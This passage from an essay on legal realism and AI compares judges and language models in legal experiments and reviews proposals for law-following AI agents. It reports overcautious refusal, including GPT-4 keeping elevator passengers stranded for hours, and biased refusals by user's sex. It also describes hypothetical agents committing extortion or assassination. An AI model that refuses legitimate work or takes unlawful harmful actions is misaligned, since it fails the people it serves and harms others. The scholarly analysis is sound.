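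An answer counted as correct if it applied the law of the state that the rule or standard pointed to. This scoring is easy to defend under Wyoming's rule. If the accident happened in Kansas, Kansas law applies, and a judge who chose Nebraska's law made a mistake or disregarded the rule. South Dakota's standard is less definite. The leading American restatement on choice of law starts from the law of the place of injury and asks whether another state has a more significant relationship to the issue. When both people live in the same state, most courts would probably choose that state's law on a question such as a damages cap. But a judge who chose the law of the place of the accident would have some legal support, and scoring that answer as wrong treats the standard as if it were a rule.

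Some of the judges' departures were also plain errors, and a decision-maker who avoids such errors is preferable whatever one's theory of judging. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong in this case, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

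Side by side, the six groups differ as follows.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 US judges | General | None detected | About 45 points |
| 299 judges in seven countries | General | 5 or 6 points, possibly chance | 9 points, possibly chance |
| 61 US judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| 91 US law students | General | Strong | None detected |
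| GPT-4o | General | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Correct every time | None |

The experiments covered only two cases, and newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Models' consistency may also depend on how evenly matched the arguments are, since Suttle and Lillis found that a better advocate could sway every model they tested. Repeating these experiments with federal judges would be difficult, but anyone can repeat them on a current model in an afternoon.

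### Do opinions hide what moves judges?

Posner attributed the models' formalism to their training data. Models learn law from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story", the formal reasoning that judges give in public. Opinions usually leave out any sympathy or institutional pressure that influenced the judge. A model trained on them should therefore reproduce how judges justify decisions without learning how judges reach them.

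The written reasons from 2016 fit this argument well, since they are short official accounts that hardly mention the defendant's character. But an opinion normally also states the facts and the result, so a program can connect the two even if the judge never does.

In that experiment, a program given only the defendant's name, and predicting that each judge would uphold Vuković's conviction and reverse Horvat's, would predict 23 of the 32 recorded decisions correctly. A program given only the precedent, and predicting that every judge would follow it, would get 16 right, no better than chance. Predicting that every judge would uphold the conviction would get 20 right. The first program would have learned something that the judges' reasons conceal, and it would need only the defendants' names and the results to learn it.

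A model can therefore learn an extra-legal factor from legal texts only if the factor leaves a trace in them. Llewellyn could see the falling market price in the cases about rejected shipments, so a model could find it too. The guild regulations behind Oliphant's cases on promises not to compete did not appear in the opinions, and neither does a judge's irritation with a lawyer. The trace must also be common enough to learn from. Real opinions differ in thousands of ways at once, whereas the 2016 experiment varied only two.

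There is good evidence that programs learn patterns nobody states. Zambrano's models picked up some habits of individual French judges from their past rulings. Models can also absorb prejudices from general text, including ones that bear on legal decisions. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models, asked to judge an invented defendant from a short statement, convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard English, though no rule makes dialect relevant to guilt. Arbel is more hopeful than most about using models to estimate what people find reasonable, but also warns that models can amplify biases in their training text and marginalize minority views.

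GPT-4o treated the two generals alike, but it may still have learned how sympathy affects judges and not acted on that pattern when asked to decide the appeal. Posner and Saran's rewordings might have revealed such knowledge but didn't. A more direct test would be to ask the model to predict what percentage of federal judges upheld each general's conviction. The law professors surveyed got this wrong, although they knew far more about judges than opinions contain. A current model might get it right simply because its training text includes the 2016 paper.

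### Looking for legal factors inside a model

Researchers have begun to look inside models for the facts that matter in legal disputes. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used a catalog of 26 factors from American trade secret lawsuits that experts had drawn up for CATO, an earlier computer system. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favors one side. For example, the defendant's case is stronger if the owner took no measures to protect the secret, and weaker if the defendant bribed one of the owner's employees. These patterns resemble Llewellyn's situation types, though they are smaller and several can occur in one case.

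Zhang and Ashley had a language model write thousands of short passages, each containing a particular factor, and had two other models check the labels. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 sampled passages. The researchers then ran the passages through three small open models and recorded the numbers each model computed as it processed them. For each factor, they fitted a probe, a formula that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to score how likely the factor is to be present.

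The researchers measured how often a probe rated a passage with the factor above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On new passages, the best probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in all three models. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average, while five features chosen at random scored about 0.55.

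These scores are less impressive than they look, as Zhang and Ashley acknowledge. A program that only counted words and pairs of words in the passages did almost as well, so the probes may have detected typical wording instead of the legal idea. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best sign both that someone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart and that the defendant had done so, though a court may need to distinguish the two. The researchers did not test whether a model's answers depend on these features, for example by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changed.

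Courts discuss all of these factors openly, so the study doesn't refute the official-story argument, but its method could be used to test it. Researchers could write passages about rejected shipments in which the market price had fallen or held steady, and look for a feature in the model that tracks the price. They could then suppress that feature while the model predicts who wins. If the prediction changed, the model would have learned to use an extra-legal factor, whether or not its explanations mentioned the price.

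### Four places the formalism could come from

Posner's explanation is about judicial opinions, but commercial models are also trained on general text, including textbooks, exam answers and student notes, which teach readers to find the authority and apply it. If the law students learned their habits from such material, GPT-4o could have too.

Later training is at least as plausible a cause. Developers reward models for using the documents they receive and discourage them from judging people by nationality. A model trained this way should treat a Serb and a Croat alike, whatever its legal texts taught it. Such training may not remove every prejudice, though. Hofmann and colleagues found that it had made models' open statements about Black people more favorable without removing their bias against African American English.

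The prompt also affects the answer. Briefs that argue a single legal question tend to draw a legal answer, while a request to predict a real judge's vote might draw a different one. Posner and Saran varied the prompt but always used a finished model, so their results can't separate the effects of judicial opinions, general text and later training.

Open models make the comparison possible, because many developers publish a "base" version that has only learned to continue text. Zhang and Ashley used base versions, so the information their probes found must have come from that first stage of training. Researchers could measure what later training adds by running the general's appeal on the base and finished versions of the same model, although the base version would need a careful prompt to act as a judge. To isolate the effect of judicial opinions, they could further train one copy of a base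 model on opinions and another on the same opinions with the results removed. If only the first copy began to favor likable defendants, it would have learned this from the link between facts and results.

### Is it a fault to follow the rule?

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely than the judges did made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. In his lecture, Posner leaned toward worse. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but for other reasons, such as students' inexperience with witnesses, lawyers and ordinary business. The students' refusal to let a man's character decide whether he was guilty seems to count in their favor.

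Departing from a rule is sometimes a merit and sometimes not. Judges who avoided the damages cap gave an injured person full compensation. Some people would call that justice, although a legislature had decided otherwise. Judges who applied the place-of-accident rule in South Dakota were probably following an old habit. Llewellyn would not have defended the gap between the two generals either. He admired situation sense, but he expected judges to resist fireside equities, such as a party's personal appeal.

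The experiments hardly tested situation sense, because the situation stayed the same. In every version, a general far from the fighting supplied an allied army. Three judges did respond to this situation, writing that the prosecution's theory would reach too far, for example by making ordinary military support a crime. All three had Horvat as the defendant. A judge who had Vuković considered a similar worry and dismissed it. Sympathy may have worked partly by changing how pressing a sensible concern about the situation seemed. If so, a judge could not easily remove the sympathy and keep the concern. A better test would keep the general's character the same, vary whether he was at the scene or whether he sent rifles or blankets, and compare how judges and models react.

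Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to AI judges that accurately predict what good human judges would decide. In his view, their output comes from correlations in legal texts rather than the kind of reasons that a valid decision requires. Posner similarly says that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The 2016 judges have the same problem, since their reasons don't explain the 45-point gap. But an accountable person signed each real judgment, and Posner thinks this matters most in close cases. He wants a human to "flip the coin" in those cases so that people can argue about the result.

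For a developer who wants an AI agent to obey the law, indifference to whether a party is likable is mostly an advantage. GPT-4o's strong response to a weak precedent is more worrying. Suppose a debt collector's agent must decide whether it may phone people at work, and the company's instructions quote a passing remark from one favorable ruling. An agent that behaved like GPT-4o might treat the remark as settling the question, whereas several of the federal judges would have asked whether it was binding. The developer could test for this by replacing the remark with an equally weak one favoring the other side. If the agent's answer reversed, it depended on which remark the instructions quoted.

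## Proposals for AI that follows the law, and their answers to the realists

A debt collector's AI agent may have to decide whether it can phone people at work when its only precedent is weak. Researchers who want AI systems to obey the law have suggested that such an agent could apply a standard learned from past decisions, predict what a court would decide, interpret the law by a method its designer has chosen, ask a person, or refuse. A rule-skeptic would ask how much of the resulting answer comes from the law and how much from the agent's designer.

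A hypothetical advertisement can serve as a test. A company tried its new thermostat in 200 homes. The average home saved 11 percent on heating, and 20 homes saved 30 percent or more. The company asks an AI agent to write an advertisement with the headline "Cut your heating bill by up to 30 percent". The headline is literally true, but many readers may expect to save about 30 percent.

American federal law forbids "deceptive" practices in trade. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. In 2012 it settled with several window makers over similar claims, and the settlements let them promise savings of "up to" some figure only if nearly all buyers were likely to save that much. But a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. The advertising industry's own code has let stores announce "up to 50% off"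 when about a tenth of the goods carry the full discount. The thermostat company meets the store standard but not the window standard. A realist might explain the difference by the buyer's situation, since a shopper can read the price tag before paying, while a homeowner sees the heating bill months later.

### Learning a standard from past decisions

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, proposed that AI systems learn what people want from the records that legal systems produce. Nay reasoned that nobody can write down in advance everything a machine should and shouldn't do, just as two companies signing a contract can't foresee every event that might affect it. Lawyers deal with this partly through standards such as "reasonable care", which are vague at first and gain content as courts apply them to different facts. A model that studied many of these applications might learn what a standard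 requires better than it could from a definition.

The proposal appeared two months before ChatGPT, and developers have since routinely trained models on huge amounts of legal text. A current model's training data probably includes text about the window makers and about sellers of diet pills who made similar promises. The model might produce a more cautious headline for the thermostat without special instruction.

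Llewellyn would probably have liked this way of learning, because it connects results with facts. But the window settlements fit a rule about home improvements, about savings that buyers can't check beforehand, or about every use of "up to". The model can't determine which from past decisions, just as later courts couldn't determine from the father's case how far to extend it. Nay conceded that law partly reflects who held political power in the past, but considered it the most legitimate record of a society's values that a machine could learn from. That is a reason to prefer legal data to other data, but it doesn't answer the realists, who doubted that the record settles new cases.

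### An agent that refuses to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, focus more on what an agent will refuse to do. They propose that AI agents serve their users loyally but only within the law, at least when the agents do the work of government officials. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so suits its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be worse for him than a late delivery.

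Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and cases directly, look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights.

Their two main illustrations are easy legal cases. In one, an AI agent working for criminals finds a sixteen-year-old who has made about $100,000 on a cryptocurrency, and threatens to send fake pornographic images of him to his family and classmates unless he hands over most of the money. In the other, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The president might be immune from prosecution, but the order would still be unlawful. Both acts are unlawful under every accepted legal method, so the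 moderate realism that Leiter defends is no objection to an agent that refuses to carry them out.

The thermostat advertisement is a harder case, first because it is unclear whether the agent has to obey the relevant law at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws should bind an agent. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and suspect that a duty to obey every law would be too burdensome. An agent that followed only the central laws would ask whether the headline is fraud, which generally requires an intent to deceive. But the federal ban on deceptive practices applies regardless of the company's intent. The designer's choice of laws could therefore decide, before the agent has interpreted anything, whether the advertisement runs.

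### Forecasting the court

If the federal ban does bind the agent, the agent still has to judge whether the headline is deceptive. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways it could do so. The first is to rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but they worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, or conclude that the law is indeterminate. Someone would also have to tell whether the agent was interpreting the law in good faith or only rationalizing. A well-written legal argument is poor evidence of good faith, as the American judges' reasons in the war-crimes experiment suggest.

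The agent could instead predict how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing because it ties the agent's judgment to people with the authority to settle legal disputes. It also avoids Hart's objection about judges, since the agent would be predicting someone else's decision. They accept that prediction may be a poor theory of what law is, but think it can be a sensible guide to action when the law is uncertain.

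They also discuss its limits. Many legal rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. Advertising law has a milder version, because many disputes end in settlements, as the window makers' did. The agent also shouldn't count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, because none of these makes an act legal.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case. When a federal court has to apply state law that the state's courts have left unclear, it predicts what the state's highest court would hold. It could not properly base that prediction on a rumor that the deciding state judge takes bribes.

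Everyone agrees about bribes, but a realist would ask about less scandalous influences, such as a judge's known sympathy for small manufacturers. If the agent takes this sympathy into account, its answer will vary with the judge. If it leaves out every extra-legal factor, it is no longer predicting a real court's decision. It is working out what a judge moved only by legal reasons would hold, and the realists claimed that such a judge could often defend more than one answer.

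An agent that acts on a forecast also needs a threshold for acceptable legal risk. Suppose it estimates a 35 percent chance that a court would find the headline deceptive. It would reject the headline if designed to tolerate a 10 percent risk, but write it if designed to tolerate 50 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should avoid every act that may be unlawful, since it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. The statute doesn't either, so a designer or regulator would have to set the number.

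Another worry is that one trial judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves, spreading any peculiarity in that judge's legal philosophy across the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should go first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. Llewellyn listed group decision among his steadying factors for a similar reason, and a panel would also reduce the influence of the individual judge's personality, which Frank emphasized.

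### Interpretive method as a setting

Kolt and colleagues survey this whole field, which they call legal alignment, and divide it into three pathways:

- AI systems can follow the content of law. The agent would ask whether the headline breaks consumer law.
- They can borrow legal methods of interpretation to read any instruction, including a company's own. If the client had asked for something "bold but honest", the agent would look for similar past requests and for the purpose of the word "honest".
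- They can copy legal structures, such as the duties that a human agent owes to a client. The agent might have to check with the company before making a claim it had no authority to make.

They list the decisions a designer has to make for the first pathway. One is the method of interpretation. The options include textualism, originalism and formalism on one side, and approaches based on purpose or intention on the other. They list this decision alongside practical matters such as which country's law applies. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that designers must decide explicitly how an agent interprets the law.

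A designer can remove the conflict of maxims that Llewellyn saw in statutory cases by choosing one method of interpretation and keeping to it, which no American legislature has managed to make judges do consistently. But the law doesn't determine which method to choose. Kolt and colleagues cite Hart, Dworkin and other theorists who disagree about what law is, and deliberately don't take sides, to build broad support for the field. That is reasonable in a survey, but a developer about to release an agent has to choose.

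Choosing an interpretive method may also settle less than it seems to. In ordinary English, a true statement can be deceptive, so a textualist and a purposivist would both have to find out how readers understand "up to 30 percent". The method matters more if the company's own rule is "Advertisements must not contain false statements". A textualist agent would approve the headline because it is true. A purposivist agent would probably reject it, because the rule is meant to keep readers from believing false things.

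Kolt and colleagues address indeterminacy directly, replying that every set of rules in natural language has this problem, including the principles that AI companies already use. They add that law offers partial remedies, such as precedent, canons of interpretation and rules about who may change the rules. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues add that law tends to be more precise than morality and has established procedures for settling disagreements. These are good comparative arguments, since an agent told only to "be fair" would have less guidance than one with a century of decisions about deceptive selling. But most legal procedures settle disputes after someone has acted, while the agent has to decide before it acts.

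Kolt and colleagues also describe law as only a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, so obeying it is necessary but not enough. An agent that found the headline lawful could still decline to write it because the headline takes advantage of hopeful readers. But they allow exceptions to the lower bound. They write that a well-aligned system should clearly disobey laws that support genocide or slavery, and that some minor violations are harmless or even desirable. So someone has to judge when an AI should obey the law, as well as what the law requires.

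### An AI constitution read like a statute

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods from law can make models agree about what a rule requires. It considers constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, a model answers a request, a copy of the model criticizes the answer under a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers under a principle, and its preferences become the scores for further training. A model therefore interprets the principles repeatedly, with nothing like a higher court to review its interpretations.

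He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They tested these on real conversations between people and chatbots, keeping 5,000 for the main measurements. For each conversation and rule, a group of interpreters answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied. If a share *p* of the interpreters answered yes, the disagreement was

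−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This quantity, called entropy, is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of five dissents, it is about 0.72.

One experiment used five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as interpreters. Without guidance, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The models split most often, in 94 percent of conversations, on the rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most conversations probably had nothing to do with equality, so the models may have disagreed about whether a reply breaks the rule by not mentioning it.

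He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, and repeated this with twelve methods. A "narrow" method kept to the ordinary meaning of the words, a "broad" one followed the rule's purpose, and the other ten came from canons that American courts use. One canon, for example, treats anything missing from an explicit list as deliberately left out. The table gives the average disagreement for the five rules that had divided the models most.

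| What the reply must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

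A shared method usually reduced disagreement, but no single method was best for every rule, and the broad one slightly increased disagreement about human control. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit because the best method was chosen after the results were known. Even so, the remaining disagreement is equivalent to one of the five models dissenting in 55 to 79 percent of the conversations. If all the models had applied the method identically, there would have been no disagreement. Hart had warned that canons can't remove uncertainty, and these figures give some idea of how much can remain.

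The other experiment changed the rules and did not restrict the choice of method. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as twelve interpreters, each using one of the twelve methods. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. They then had a smaller model rewrite those rules and tried two ways of guiding it.

One way was to show it three conversations that had caused disagreement and ask for ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The other way was to train the small model by reinforcement learning, with a score that rewarded agreement and penalized large changes to the text:

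score = 0.8 × (1 − average disagreement) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

The table shows shortened forms of the versions they selected as best. All came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the five rules together.

| Original: the reply must … | Revised: the reply must … | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
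| respect privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

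Seven people checked whether the new versions kept the original meaning. On average, they judged that all five versions in the table did, but that the versions produced by prompting alone did so for only one rule in five. In one failure, the rule about long-term risks became a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

### Agreement and correctness

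Agreement among interpreters is not enough. They can easily agree about the song rule, for example, because almost no reply contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a rule for consistency doesn't guarantee that it still does what its author wanted, and they recommend human review of the result.

Even the approved versions may have changed more than the reviewers noticed. "Oppose torture" can require the AI to speak out against torture, while any reply about cooking or travel satisfies "do not promote torture". Much of the improvement in the first three rules may come from settling how they apply to unrelated conversations, which is useful but different from settling hard cases about torture or privacy.

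Suppose the company's rule in the advertisement example is "Do not mislead readers about savings", and its interpreters disagree about the thermostat headline. A rewritten rule could forbid any figure that fewer than half of the tested homes reached, and the headline would break it under all twelve methods. Another version could forbid any figure that fewer than one home in ten reached, and the headline would satisfy it under all twelve. Both versions would score perfectly on agreement, so the score can't show which one is right, and somebody still has to decide what share of homes must reach the advertised savings.

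The two experiments also suggest that disagreement has more than one source. None of the five rules that most divided the five models was among the five on which one model's answers depended most on the method. The equality rule divided the models more than any other, but when He and colleagues tried different methods on Qwen2.5 alone, its answers about that rule varied less than its answers about any of the other 55. For that rule, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Llewellyn's conflicting maxims explain disagreement between methods, while disagreement between models that use the same method is closer to what Frank described.

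The experiments used different rules and different interpreters, so they can't show which remedy works better. The researchers also didn't test whether the five models agreed about the rewritten rules, or train a model on those rules to see whether it behaved more consistently. Newer models may well follow a prescribed method more faithfully.

### Principles and precedents together

Caputo would give a model both principles and decided cases. Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole, and Caputo connects this view with constitutional AI. He connects case-based methods that treat reviewers' past decisions as precedents with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's emphasis on reasoning by analogy from particular cases. In Caputo's account, a judge starts from the rules and looks for patterns in the precedents. If several patterns fit equally well,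 she chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. She then gives reasons, which guide whoever decides the next case.

Suppose the advertising agent has two stored decisions. Reviewers approved a store's "up to 50% off" sale in which a tenth of the goods were half price. They rejected a diet pill's "lose up to 20 pounds" claim because only one customer in thousands had lost that much. Two rules fit both decisions. The first allows an "up to" claim if at least a tenth of buyers or goods reach the figure, and the second allows it if buyers can check the benefit before they pay. The thermostat headline passes under the first rule but fails under the second.

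On Caputo's account, a principle should now break the tie. The checking rule fits better if the agent's principles include protecting people from claims they can't verify, and the tenth rule fits better if they include helping a client make its strongest truthful case. An agent with both principles has to weigh them, and Caputo asks whose values should guide such choices. Dworkin would look for the answer that best justifies the whole body of decisions. A realist would doubt that such an answer always exists, and would expect the agent's training to determine the choice.

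Combining principles with precedents still has advantages over using either alone, because each rules out some ways of applying the other. If reviewers confirm the agent's decision and store it with the reason for it, the next thermostat company should get the same treatment. The realists' objection is strongest for the first decision of a new kind and weakens as similar decisions accumulate, provided the agent can tell which decisions are similar.

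### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by their source in what it calls a chain of command. Neither a user nor a business customer can override the rule that the model must comply with applicable law. This settles what a model should do when a client asks for something plainly illegal, but not whether the thermostat headline is illegal. Kolt and colleagues also point out that OpenAI gives only a few short scenarios to explain how to interpret a principle such as fairness.

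Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the much longer revised version of January 2026, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the judgment of its model, Claude. It includes the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh, and expects conscience to act as a backstop where the law would permit something terrible. This is close to the idea of law as a lower bound.

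Anthropic also chose how the constitution itself should be interpreted. Where the text is unclear, Claude should adopt the reading that makes the document most coherent, in light of its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. This method is closer to Dworkin's than to textualism. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts for itself, not text it drafts for someone else, so whether Claude should write the advertisement's headline depends mainly on weighing the possible harm to readers against the benefit to the client.

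A realist could hardly accuse Anthropic of claiming that the text decides everything. Its approach depends on something like Llewellyn's situation sense, which raises the same question of whose sense is being used. If two companies had identical constitutions but trained their models differently, the models could treat the thermostat headline differently.

### Asking a person, or refusing

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the agent to consult human lawyers in hard cases. In the workshop report, they add that an agent would be much less useful if it had to do this for every legal question. An agent could easily ask a lawyer about one headline, but an agent that writes thousands of versions for different readers would need a lawyer's general guidance, which it would then have to interpret.

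It also matters whom the agent asks. Kolt and colleagues note that under agency law, a human agent must sometimes seek clarification from the client. The thermostat company can explain what it wants, but it can't make a misleading headline lawful, and it has an interest in the answer. A lawyer is a better choice because she has legal training and can explain her judgment and take responsibility for it, though she would also have to forecast or interpret, so the indeterminacy would remain.

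She might well suggest different wording, such as "Homes in our test saved 11 percent on average, and one in ten saved at least 30 percent". The agent could offer this without asking anyone. A textualist, a purposivist and almost any judge would accept it, so the agent would no longer need to know whether the original headline was lawful. The new wording would be somewhat less appealing, but for many doubtful acts a small change like this is probably the best answer.

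The agent has to notice the doubt before it can know to ask or reword. The measure that He and colleagues used could help. The agent could judge its own draft under each of the twelve methods and treat a split of eight to four or closer as a warning. This would catch doubts that come from conflicting methods, though it would miss a case in which all twelve readings agree but ordinary readers don't.

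If the agent can't resolve the doubt, it could refuse. Under OpenAI's specification, a model should default to inaction if two of its highest rules conflict. Refusing to write an advertisement does little harm, but inaction is not always so safe. In a test described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 chose to close the doors and stay put. It made the same choice when told that eight hours had passed, and again after another eight, by which time one of the passengers was crying.

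In the workshop report's military example, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target endangers the soldiers who depend on it. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn from crime statistics to refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. The user's sex would then be an extra-legal factor. Developers could test for its influence by sending the agent identical doubtful requests under men's and women's names and comparing the refusal rates.

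Widespread refusal could also keep the law from developing. If every company's agent avoided "up to" claims about energy savings, the Federal Trade Commission would have none to challenge, and no court would rule on whether they are deceptive. The agents' caution would in effect ban the claims, although no legislature or court had done so. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. This is one reason they think an agent should sometimes act even when it predicts that the act may be unlawful.
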